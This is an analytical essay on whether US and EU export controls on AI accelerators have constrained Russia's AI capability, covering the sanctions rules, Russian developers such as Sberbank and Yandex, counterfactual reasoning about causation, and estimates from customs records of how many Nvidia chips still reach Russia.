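# Whether compute sanctions constrain Russian AI capability

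## The controls and the Russian AI industry they apply to

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and a group of allied governments have banned the sale to Russia of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The ban was part of a much larger set of trade and financial sanctions, and the officials who drafted it were more concerned with missiles and aircraft than with AI. Russia's AI industry relied on foreign hardware, and no factory in the country could make the chips. Its two large developers were the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, and the government had declared AI a national priority.

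### Accelerators, training and inference

The chips in question are accelerators, processors that do the arithmetic of AI (mostly multiplying large tables of numbers) many thousands of operations at a time. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, whose early products drew images for video games. Nvidia still sells gaming cards, as well as small modules called Jetson for robots and drones, so a count of "Nvidia chips" in Russia can cover very different products. Data-centre accelerators such as the H100 are faster, hold more memory and have connections that let thousands of them work as one machine.

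Training is what calls for thousands. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts those numbers over and over until the model predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Take a model of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of a large open-weight model that Meta released in 2024:

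$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One H100 would therefore need about 500 years. A thousand would need six months, and ten thousand would need less than three weeks.

That arithmetic assumes the accelerators work in step, which is the hard part. Each one processes its share of the text and computes how the parameters should change, and then all of them must pool their results before the next step can begin. A slow connection anywhere leaves the rest idle. The model is also too large for one accelerator, since its parameters and the running tallies that training keeps for each of them fill more than a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. It has to be split across many accelerators with fast connections between them, so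 a thousand accelerators in separate offices could not serve as a training cluster.

Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, has much looser hardware requirements than training. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a single server with eight accelerators holds the whole model comfortably. Because users' requests are independent of one another, an operator can spread them over old, mixed and scattered machines. Serving millions of people still takes a lot of hardware, but the operator can add it a few servers at a time.

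### The American rule of February 2022

The United States had restricted technology sales to Russia before. *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (Epifanova, 2023), a study for the German Council on Foreign Relations, traces the modern controls to the annexation of Crimea in 2014. It also mentions that in 2013 the United States sanctioned T-Platforms, a leading Russian builder of supercomputers, on suspicion of breaking export rules. These measures were narrow. Russia went on digitising its economy through the following decade with little visible trouble, as Re: Russia's *Artisanal Digital Authoritarianism* (2023) points out.

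The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) took effect on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, mainly through the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The new rule required a licence to send Russia any item in categories 3 to 9 of the list, and the bureau announced that it would refuse nearly all applications. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers, so the rule covered accelerators without singling out AI. The bureau named the defence, aerospace and maritime sectors as its main targets. Thea Rozman Kendler, the official in charge, made a broader promise in a statement quoted in *Broad New Export Controls Imposed on Russia*: "Russia's access to cutting-edge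 U.S. and partner country technology will halt."

The rule is broader than the better-known American controls on China, which began in October 2022 and target advanced computing above set performance levels. The rule on Russia has no performance threshold. The bureau deliberately included many low-grade items that had not needed a licence for Russia before, because aircraft, ships and electronics depend on them and Russia cannot make them. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, described the general intention as letting purely commercial goods through while stopping even lower-level technology that might have military applications. AI accelerators are hard to classify this way, since the same chip can run a bank's chatbot and an army's targeting software.

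A rule about American exports alone would have missed most of the chips that matter. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, and other firms in other countries build them into servers. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by looking at how a product came to be made. It has two tests:

- **Product.** The item is the "direct product" of American software or technology on the control list, or it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product.
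- **Destination.** The parties know that the item is going to Russia, or that it will go into something made in Russia or bound for Russia.

An item that meets both tests falls under American law wherever it is and whoever owns it, and it needs an American licence. Advanced chips almost always meet the product test because, as Epifanova observes, chipmakers produce hardly any high-end chips without US software or tools. The destination test also applies along supply chains. Suppose a factory in one country makes a chip, a firm in a second country builds it into a server, and a dealer in a third sells the server to Moscow. The bureau's licence requirement covers shipments to "any destination", so even the shipment from the first country to the second needs a licence if the parties know the chip will end up in Moscow.

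Whether a seller has broken the rules then depends on what it knew. American regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot escape liability by ignoring signs that the goods will go to Russia. But a manufacturer that sells in good faith to a dealer with no visible Russian connection has not broken the rules. The dealer who ships the goods on to Russia has, but may well be in a country whose police have no interest in the matter.

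The bureau also wrote a stricter direct product rule for Russian military buyers. It covers even everyday goods that are not on the control list, except food, medicine and some mass-market encryption products, and the bureau's policy is to refuse every license application. The United States had already used a direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei, but Russia was the first country to face one.

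The United States exempted countries whose governments promised similar controls. The first list covered 32 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not on the list, so the American rule applied directly to TSMC.

### Europe, the listings and the suppliers' exit

A day later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) rewrote the Union's 2014 sanctions law to prohibit the sale to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and a separate list of advanced technology. The restrictions resemble the American ones, but the enforcement system is weaker. Member states agree on the restrictions together, but each national authority handles its own licensing and enforcement, and there is no European counterpart to the Bureau of Industry and Security. EU law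 also has no close equivalent to the foreign direct product rule. It applies to people and companies in the Union and to goods that leave it.

Besides restricting goods, governments have sanctioned particular buyers. In February 2022 the bureau moved 45 Russian organisations onto its Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled items without a licence, and by the middle of 2023 the list had more than 450 entries based in Russia. The EU's own list had 506, most of which were also on the American list. Sberbank came under a heavier measure. The US Treasury froze its American assets on 6 April 2022 and forbade Americans to deal with it, and the EU froze its European assets that July. This makes it harder for Sberbank to buy accelerators than the chip ban alone would, because a supplier with American business cannot accept the bank's money for anything.

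Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying Russia almost immediately, according to Dobrynin's 2025 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*. TSMC's exit also hurt Russia's own chip designers, because TSMC had been manufacturing their Elbrus and Baikal processors. These general-purpose processors are no substitute for AI accelerators, but they were the closest thing Russia had to a modern domestic chip industry. Epifanova found in 2023, however, that only a minority of Western technology firms had left the Russian market completely, and that many others' products and services remained on sale there.

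### What the law forbids now

The American ban has grown since 2022. The original rule covered only seven of the Commerce Control List's ten categories. eCFR's *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, current to July 2026, requires a licence for every classified item on the list, and the same requirement now applies to Belarus. The foreign direct product rule has also widened to cover any item on the control list, plus goods in two supplementary lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*.

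The bureau still refuses applications by default, but it considers them case by case in a few categories, such as flight safety, humanitarian needs, space cooperation between governments, and the Russian subsidiaries of American and allied companies. Some small exemptions, including those for travellers' baggage and journalists' equipment, need no application. None of these exceptions helps a Russian-owned company that wants to buy H100s.

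Articles 2a and 2b of EU Regulation 833/2014 set out the ban on advanced technology, and Annex VII lists the goods it covers. Mondaq's *EU Adopts 20th Package Against Russia* reports that the goods added in April 2026 include laboratory glassware and high-performance lubricants, which suggests that the EU had already listed the more obvious goods. The same package placed 60 more organisations under tighter limits on dual-use goods, according to the *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia* (2026). The European Commission proposed a 22nd package on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026), it would mostly affect banks, oil refining, tankers and sport, but would also target third countries that help Russia evade sanctions.

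The EU and the United States have recently begun to control the rental of computing power as well as the sale of chips. The EU has restricted AI and GPU services for Russian entities since November 2025, and the United States followed a year later with a rule on foreign data centres.

### The Russian developers and where they started

Russia's two main AI laboratories are Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, which runs the country's leading search engine. Sberbank makes GigaChat, a language model and chatbot, and Kandinsky, which generates images and now video. Its chief executive, German Gref, hosts Russia's main AI conference, AI Journey, where the bank showed new versions of both models in November 2026. Yandex makes the voice assistant Alice and its own language models.

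The Russian state was interested in AI before the war. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a 2019 presidential decree set out a national AI strategy to 2030. Since then the state has shifted its emphasis towards what officials call sovereign AI, meaning models that Russian companies build themselves and that give answers the state can accept. Dobrynin quotes Putin complaining in 2023 that Western language models "ignore and cancel Russian culture". Russian models can displease the authorities too. In 2024 the former president Dmitry Medvedev called the makers of Alice cowards because the assistant would not answer a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist.

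This sovereignty has never extended to hardware. Russia produces no advanced chips, and the supercomputers on which its companies train models date from before the invasion, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). The November 2021 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, included seven in Russia. Yandex owned three and Sberbank two, all five built around Nvidia accelerators. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, ranked 19th.

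Russia was weaker in research. Vanian (2022), in *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers from Russia in 2019, more than 1,500 from China and more than 2,000 from the United States. The Russian figure is doubtful because the same article reports 911 papers that Russians wrote with Americans in 2021 alone. The two counts must use different definitions. Still, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Vanian that Russia lagged other countries before the war, and no plausible recount would put it near China or the United States.

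Russia did better in computer vision and image generation. The Moscow metro had used facial recognition with its cameras since 2020, and the social network VKontakte used software from the Russian start-up NtechLab to identify people in photographs. In late 2021 Sberbank released ruDALL-E, a Russian-language answer to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and Kandinsky followed in the summer of 2022. An AI expert close to Sberbank's team, whom Dobrynin does not name, believed that Russia had a chance of becoming a world leader in image generation. Kandinsky came out months after the invasion, which Dobrynin presents as the moment that promise collapsed. Sanctions on new chips don't affect the chips a company already owns, so any effect on its models was bound to show later.

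### Two readings of what followed

On one view, Russia has got around the controls. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) describes a trade through hundreds of intermediaries, most of which shipped only once, and Jetson modules have been found in the wreckage of weapons fired at Ukraine. According to this argument, a ban that so many small firms can evade raises prices and causes delays but does not keep determined buyers from the hardware.

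The opposing view is that the controls have held Russia back, and that smuggling shows how badly it needs what it cannot buy openly. Dobrynin describes grey imports that arrive slowly, in small quantities and without a valid Nvidia warranty. Putin told the AI Journey conference in November 2026 that complex components, electricity and power grids were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race.

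## What would count as a real constraint

Russia can have enough chips for drones, as Jetson modules in weapon wreckage suggest, and still have too few for large language models, as its ageing supercomputers suggest, because a large language model needs far more hardware than a drone. The word "constrain" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a buyer waits a year for chips, pays double for them, or never gets any.

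### Four capabilities and three effects

Training a frontier model takes the most hardware. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. The frontier also keeps advancing, so a Russian laboratory that matched GPT-4 today would be more than three years behind.

Training a competitive national model from scratch is a lower bar, because the model only has to be good enough for Russian users, or the Russian state, to prefer it to a foreign one. Sberbank's GigaChat is the main attempt. "From scratch" matters because several Russian models were built on foreign ones. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* describes tests in which the newspaper Novaya Gazeta found that T-Bank built its T-Pro 2.0 on the Chinese model Qwen3-32B and that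 the telecoms company MTS used an earlier Qwen model.

T-Bank and MTS demonstrated a different capability, adapting existing models and serving them across an economy, which doesn't require a giant cluster. People easily confuse this with training, as two speakers at a 2026 Sberbank conference showed. Gref was talking about training when he said that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of compute, as the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, was talking about adoption when he told the same audience that how people use a model is becoming much more important.

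AI in weapons needs its own category because the software often runs on a small chip inside the weapon. Sokolov points out in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia lags years behind in developing AI but still fields AI-capable weapons that use smuggled components.

The controls could affect each capability in three ways. They could deny it to Russia entirely, delay it, or let Russia get it on time but only by spending more money or engineers' hours, or by accepting a lower-quality result.

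Denial and delay are harder to tell apart than they look. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI chips, discusses a common objection to compute controls, which is that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of capability. Suppose a model needs a training run of $F$ FLOP today and the largest run a Russian laboratory can manage is $C$. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year and the laboratory's own compute grows by a factor of $h$, it catches up after

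$$t = \frac{\ln(F/C)}{\ln(g \times h)} \text{ years}$$

If a laboratory has a tenth of the compute it needs for a given capability, the requirement falls threefold a year and the laboratory adds no hardware, the wait is just over two years. If it also increases its compute by half each year, the wait is about eighteen months. These rates are illustrative, but they show why controls tend only to delay access to a fixed capability. Developers with more compute, however, benefit from the same algorithms and, according to the paper, will very likely stay ahead. A control could therefore keep Russia behind the frontier indefinitely, while only delaying its access to capabilities that were once at the frontier.

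Crossing the capabilities with the effects gives twelve separate questions:

| Capability | Denial | Delay | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | | | |
| Training a competitive national model from scratch | | | |
| Adapting and serving existing models across the economy | | | |
| AI in weapons | | | |

To fill a cell, one has to show that the effect happened and that the controls caused it. For the delay to a national model, that means comparing the date on which Sberbank released a model of a certain quality with an estimate of when it would have done so with all the accelerators it could afford. Gref told the conference that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months, but that gap is not a measure of the delay. If Sberbank would have trailed by four months without the controls, they account for two. Gref also has an obvious interest in blaming the gap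 on hardware.

The other cells need different evidence. For frontier denial, one would compare the largest cluster a Russian company can assemble with the cluster a frontier run needs, then check whether a shortage of chips explains the gap. For the cost of serving models, a good start would be to compare the hourly price of a rented accelerator in Moscow with the price in a country without controls. For weapons, the evidence would be the price of a guidance module and whether that price led factories to cut output.

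Russian use of cloud GPUs rose 507 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. This makes it very hard to argue that the controls have denied Russia the ability to serve models, though they could still have caused long delays and very high prices.

The size of the effect also matters. If the controls double the price Sberbank pays for accelerators but it still buys as many as it planned, they have only raised its costs. They can reasonably be called a real constraint on Russian AI only if they reduce capability, for example if Sberbank buys half as many accelerators and trains a smaller model.

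### Russia with chips

Whether sanctions are a real constraint depends on how Russia's AI capability compares with what it would have been without them. The philosopher David Lewis held that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis determined what would have happened by considering the possible world most like the real one, with the past held fixed until just before the cause occurs.

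In that world, the only change is that Russian companies can buy accelerators. Russia still invades Ukraine, Western governments still impose financial sanctions, engineers still emigrate, and Ukrainian drones still hit Sber and Yandex data centres, as they did in October 2026 according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

To measure the effect of the chip ban, we should imagine Russia without the ban but still having invaded. If we also removed the invasion, because the ban would not have happened without it, we might blame the ban for the engineers and foreign investors Russia lost because of the invasion. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking and ruled it out, since it attributes the effects of an event's cause to the event itself.

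Most of the spending gap between the United States and Russia would exist under any export policy, so comparing the two countries is a poor way to measure the effect of sanctions. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are on course for $635 billion to $665 billion of capital spending in 2026, by IntelliNews' figures, or roughly a quarter of Russia's annual economic output.

Russia's own imports in 2021 are also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of sanctions. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, carried by To Vima, found that Russian imports of GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level. But that level predates ChatGPT, and without sanctions Russia would probably have imported far more in 2024 than in 2021, like most large economies, so 84 percent may understate the shortfall. It may also overstate the effect of sanctions, because the war has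 left Russian companies with less to spend and, as the Atlantic Council notes, the figure misses some shipments through third countries. Nobody knows the sizes of these errors well enough to estimate their combined effect.

To be "free to buy" chips, Sberbank would need an exemption from the asset freeze as well as from the chip ban, and a company willing to sell to it. Some American companies left Russia voluntarily, and Nvidia might have done the same. If so, the ban itself had less effect than the absence of chips suggests. Assuming a willing seller therefore favors the view that the controls matter.

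### An official attempt at a counterfactual

*Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the most careful official estimate of how Russia's economy as a whole would have performed without the events of 2022. No single country is similar enough to Russia to serve as a comparison, so GAO used synthetic control, a method that combines several countries into one comparison.

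1. **Choose the pool.** GAO wanted countries similar to Russia that the sanctions had not affected. It left out Venezuela, which is under sanctions itself, and countries that sold more crude oil to the EU after the invasion, since they may have been filling the gap that Russia left. Twenty countries had usable data.
2. **Find the weights.** GAO looked for the mixture of countries that best matched Russia's averages for 2017 to 2021 on eight measures, including growth, inflation, income per head and dependence on oil. The best match was 38 percent Poland, 24 percent Mexico, 21 percent Azerbaijan, 12 percent Saudi Arabia and 5 percent Algeria, with a trace of Sudan.
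3. **Subtract.** The estimated effect in each year is Russia's actual growth minus the growth of the mixture:

$$\text{gap}_t = Y_{\text{Russia},t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

4. **Test for chance.** GAO ran the same calculation on 15 other countries as if each had been the one hit in 2022. If many of them showed gaps as large as Russia's, the Russian result would mean little.

Russia's growth in 2022 was 6.3 percentage points below the mixture's, the most extreme gap among the 16 countries. The p-value is therefore one in 16, or 0.06, the lowest a test with 16 countries can produce. The estimate stayed between 5.4 and 7.6 points when GAO varied the pool one country at a time. Russia grew faster than the mixture in 2023 and 2024, by 2.5 and 1.2 points, but neither gap was close to statistically significant.

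These growth rates don't show that the damage had gone by 2023, because an economy that loses 6 percent and then grows normally remains 6 percent smaller than it would have been. Military spending also rose from 3.6 percent of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 7.1 percent in 2024, and building tanks raises GDP without making a country more productive. The comparison may also make Russia look better than it should in 2023. Poland, the largest ingredient in the mixture, is an EU member bordering Ukraine, and the war may be part of the reason its growth slowed almost to nothing that year.

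A bigger problem is that the subtraction includes everything that happened to Russia in 2022 but not to the comparison countries: the invasion, the sanctions, the departure of workers and the central bank's emergency measures. GAO says it could not separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war. To do so with this method, it would have needed countries that had launched a similar war without being sanctioned, and there were none.

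The effect of the chip ban is even harder to isolate than the effect of the sanctions as a whole, because the ban is a small part of them. Researchers cannot construct a comparison case that, like Russia, is at war and short of money and engineers but can freely buy accelerators. The evidence has to come from what Russian laboratories tried to order, what they paid, which machines they trained on and which projects they dropped.

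GAO also read nearly 300 press releases and questioned officials to find out what the sanctions were supposed to achieve. It identified three broad aims: to hurt Russia's economy, to hinder its war effort and to hold those responsible to account. None of the three departments in charge, Commerce, Treasury and State, had set objectives with measurable outcomes and targets. Commerce did estimate that Russia was paying about 135 percent more for microelectronics than before the invasion, and that in 2023 it imported $5 billion less in critical goods than it had probably wanted. But without a target, no one can tell whether 135 percent is a good result. Commerce agreed that it should set targets, Treasury agreed in principle, and State agreed in part but objected to "narrow, fixed, and measurable outcomes".

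Keeping Russia from advanced AI was not among the three aims. The aim is clearer in the debate over China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a policy meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, though it predicts that export controls alone will fail to do this. A control that only causes delay can succeed by that standard, but it would fail if the aim were denial. Success therefore depends on what the makers of a control wanted, which is a separate question from whether the control causes a constraint on Russia.

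### When Russia would have failed anyway

Suppose Russia lacked the money or the people to train a frontier model, even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Would the controls have constrained it in that case?

Lawyers and philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. In the Legal Theory Lexicon's (2004) firing squad example, Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary. The usual legal test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. When this test is applied to Alice and Cynthia separately, neither counts as a cause of Ben's death.

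One argument that the controls did constrain Russia is that denying it leads to an absurd conclusion. If the chip ban doesn't count because Russia lacked the money anyway, and the lack of money doesn't count because of the chip ban, then nothing kept Russia from the frontier. Anglo-American courts reject this reasoning in cases like Alice and Cynthia's and hold both liable. There is also a practical argument that the chip ban is worth having even while other obstacles are enough to stop Russia, because the war may end, oil prices may rise, or a rich partner may offer to pay, and then the ban becomes the obstacle that stops it.

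The case against counting a redundant control as a constraint is that the firing squad is the wrong comparison. A frontier model needs chips, money, engineers and electricity, and lacking any one of them is enough to prevent it. Courts treat failures to act differently from shots fired, and mostly hold nobody liable when several people each fail to prevent a harm and any one failure would have been enough for it to happen. More importantly, a government deciding whether to keep a control wants to know what would change if it lifted the control. If nothing would change, the control has no effect for now, however a court would assign liability. Some of the other obstacles also predate the ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Russia's stock market was worth 45 percent of GDP in 2020, against 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States, and takes this as a sign of poor economic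 development.

The argument that compute sanctions don't constrain Russian AI capability is stronger as an account of their effect today. The argument that they do rests on their value as insurance if Russia's circumstances changed. The answer could also be a matter of degree, based on how many other obstacles would have to disappear before the ban became decisive. The ban would bear full responsibility if there were none, and perhaps a quarter if there were three.

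Evidence can sometimes show which of several possible constraints actually stopped a project. If Sberbank had found the money and staff for a 25,000-GPU cluster and Nvidia had then refused the order because of the ban, the ban would have stopped the project, even if a lack of electricity would have stopped it a year later. If no Russian company ever drew up such an order, something other than the ban probably stopped it first. But companies don't usually budget for purchases they know to be illegal, so the absence of such orders after February 2022 proves little, and plans from before the invasion are more informative.

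The problem mostly arises at the frontier, because a laboratory either reaches it or does not. A laboratory training a national model with half the accelerators it wants will run fewer experiments or settle for a smaller model, whatever else it lacks, so more chips would probably help it at least a little.

### Evidence that misleads

The effect of export controls depends on how many chips arrive, what kind they are, and whether anyone can assemble them in one place. Smuggling is usually cited as proof that controls have failed. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), for example, concludes from two cases in March 2026 that restricting exports does not prevent buyers from obtaining American hardware. Some buyers do obtain it, but there would be smuggling cases whether a control let through 1 percent of the chips or 90 percent. A more sensible aim than stopping all smuggling, which one expert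 gave to The Cipher Brief, is to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale".

A strong model doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, either. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the American rules of 2022 and that Washington did not ban them until October 2023. RAND argues that DeepSeek's success revealed a gap in the early rules rather than showing that controls can't work. Similarly, a model that a Russian company trained on machines from before the invasion is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on new ones.

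The opposite mistake is to treat any shortage as proof that sanctions work. Free Russia Foundation's *The evolution of the US–Russia sanctions regime* concludes that "sanctions are working", and also reports that more than 200,000 shipments of restricted microelectronics reached Russia between 2022 and early 2024. Both could be true, but Russia's difficulties alone don't show that sanctions are working. Companies all over the world have struggled to get accelerators since 2022, and a Russian company free to order them would have faced the same shortage. Some weaknesses of Russian AI have nothing to do with chips. For example, Sber's censorship filter is so strict that it makes GigaChat unusable, according to The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race*.

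Russia's stated ambitions are poor evidence of whether sanctions constrain its AI capability. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argues that those ambitions should have collapsed under sanctions but did not, and cites the number of AI sessions at the St Petersburg economic forum and a forecast of the Russian AI market in 2034. Neither figure shows how much compute Russia has. A missed target would not prove that the controls had worked either, since governments with free access to chips also miss targets.

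Some targets are also too vague to judge. Russia plans to expand its compute to one exaflop by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations a second. About a thousand H100s could reach that in theory in the low-precision arithmetic of AI training, but it would take about fifteen thousand in the high-precision arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use.

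## How many AI chips still reach Russia

No government or company publishes a count of the accelerators that enter Russia. Researchers work from customs records, other countries' export figures, estimates of Russian dealers' sales, and remarks by firms in the trade. Each source misses something different, and the two best-known figures, when annualized, differ by a factor of about thirty.

### What Yle found in the customs records

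In early December 2026, Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, estimated from customs records that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022. Morales's figure of $108 million appears to be the same sum in dollars. Most of the goods were already on an EU or American sanctions list when they were exported, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas*, a Latvian summary of the investigation.

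More than 300 companies supplied the goods. Most are registered in China, and about 80 have come under American or European sanctions, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026), a Russian-language summary. Others were in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Most suppliers made only one shipment. The average supplier sent about €330,000 worth of goods in nearly five years, which might buy one or two AI servers.

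The 80 sanctioned companies are weaker evidence of enforcement than they seem, because so many suppliers made only one shipment. Sanctioning a company after its only delivery doesn't stop any chips, though it may frighten other dealers. Customs records don't show why so many suppliers appear only once. Some may be shell companies that their owners discarded after use, and others may be ordinary dealers who sold one server to Russia and then decided not to sell more. Enforcement failed against the shell companies but may have deterred the dealers.

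Two of the intermediaries were Finnish, and their cases show how hard the records are to interpret. Luminor, a logistics company near Helsinki, delivered Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions and denies them. The other company, Finnlife, is listed only as a logistics intermediary in the documents for a different Mayak shipment, which came from Turkey. Its owner told journalists that the company had broken no sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The customs data described that shipment as Nvidia computer equipment, so it could have contained AI accelerators or just network cards.

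Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after invading Ukraine, so journalists mostly depend on copies of customs records that commercial firms obtain and sell. For an earlier investigation of Finnish exporters, Yle used records from an unidentified foreign commercial operator, along with police files, court documents and a commercial database, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Outsiders can't easily check how complete these copies are. The recorded values may also be too low, because importers declare them and pay less tax when they declare less.

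Even so, Russian import records are probably better evidence than the UN trade data behind the Wall Street Journal's estimate of an 84 percent fall. The UN data depend heavily on what other countries report exporting to Russia, and an exporter who breaks sanctions has a strong reason to name a different destination. The Russian importer has little to hide from Russian customs. Since 2022 Russia has allowed parallel import (bringing in listed foreign brands without the maker's consent), so a Moscow company can declare a server openly even if its seller broke American law.

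### Why TAdviser's figure is so much larger

TAdviser, a Russian technology research and news company, estimated that the Russian market for accelerators was worth 62.7 billion roubles in 2025. That is about $750 million at the year's average exchange rate, or seven times the total Yle found for almost five years. Nvidia accounted for about 84 percent of the units.

However, the best seller was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that cost about $300 when Nvidia launched it in 2023 and has a tenth of the memory of an H100. TAdviser evidently counts gaming cards as "accelerators", along with data-centre chips. Nvidia's share of units is also a poor measure of how many AI chips reach Russia, because a gaming card and a $30,000 H100 each count as one unit.

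Both figures can be right, probably mainly because they count different goods. Yle searched for Nvidia products, but other companies, such as Asus and MSI, build most of the gaming cards that use Nvidia chips and sell them under their own names. Many of these cards may not have appeared as Nvidia goods, depending on how importers filled in the forms and how Yle searched them. The same problem affects the hardware that matters most for AI, since the records may list a Supermicro or Dell server with eight H100s inside under the server maker's name.

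Valuation explains another part of the difference. Customs records give a declared value at the border, while a market estimate normally reflects what Russian customers pay, including tax, transport and the margins of everyone who handled the goods. The records also have gaps, because Russia belongs to a customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and goods that move between members don't go through ordinary customs clearance at the Russian border.

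Yle's total averages about $23 million a year, while TAdviser's figure for a single year is $750 million, more than thirty times as much. If Russian customers paid twice the declared value for their hardware, TAdviser's figure would correspond to a declared value of $375 million, still sixteen times Yle's annual average. A sharp rise in imports by 2025 could explain part of the remaining gap, but most of it must be goods that Yle did not count, either because they carried another brand or because they were missing from the records.

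Yle's figure is a minimum for the trade in Nvidia products, so it is a mistake to quote it as the total value of Nvidia chips in Russia. It is a worse mistake to quote TAdviser's figure as Russian spending on AI hardware, because it includes a great many cards that will only run games. If TAdviser's survey is reliable, its figure is closer to a maximum for AI chips in 2025.

### From dollars to accelerators

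A total in dollars sets a limit on the number of chips. If the recorded trade was worth $V$ and the cheapest accelerator of the relevant kind cost $p$, the number of accelerators $N$ cannot have been more than

$$N_{\max} = \frac{V}{p}$$

Chinese black-market prices give a reasonable value for $p$. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes one network that reportedly moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, or $31,250 a chip. It also reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents servers to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $33,800 each. Russian buyers pay more, reportedly close to $1 million for the best Nvidia servers, or about $125,000 per accelerator in a machine with eight.

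| Price per accelerator | Where the price comes from | Most that $108 million could buy |
|---|---|---|
| $31,250 | Network supplying China | about 3,460 |
| $33,800 | Megaspeed's imports | about 3,190 |
| $125,000 | Top server in Russia, eight accelerators | about 860 |

Even at the lowest price, the trade that Yle recorded could have included at most about 3,500 accelerators of the H100's class. The A100, the H100's predecessor, sold for around $10,000, so $108 million would have bought 10,800 of them. But an A100 does only about a third as much AI arithmetic per second as an H100, so the limit on total computing power would hardly change.

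The true number is lower because the $108 million also covers gaming cards, network equipment and Jetson modules. If a third of the money went on data-centre accelerators, for example, it would have bought about 1,150. These would have arrived over nearly five years and gone to many different buyers. Some may not have been what the buyers ordered. www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026) reports that altered components are hard to tell from genuine ones without laboratory tests, and that some fail only under heavy load. The article is about computer parts in general, but AI training would put chips under that kind of load.

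A bigger objection is that the calculation puts a limit only on recorded trade. If most H100s entered Russia inside servers with another company's name on them, Yle's total could miss nearly all of them. TAdviser's figure for the whole 2025 market gives a rough check. Spent entirely on H100s, that money would have bought about 24,000 at the lowest price in the table, or 6,000 at the Russian price. The real number must be far below either, since some of the money went on gaming cards. A few thousand data-centre accelerators a year seems possible, but tens of thousands would be very hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

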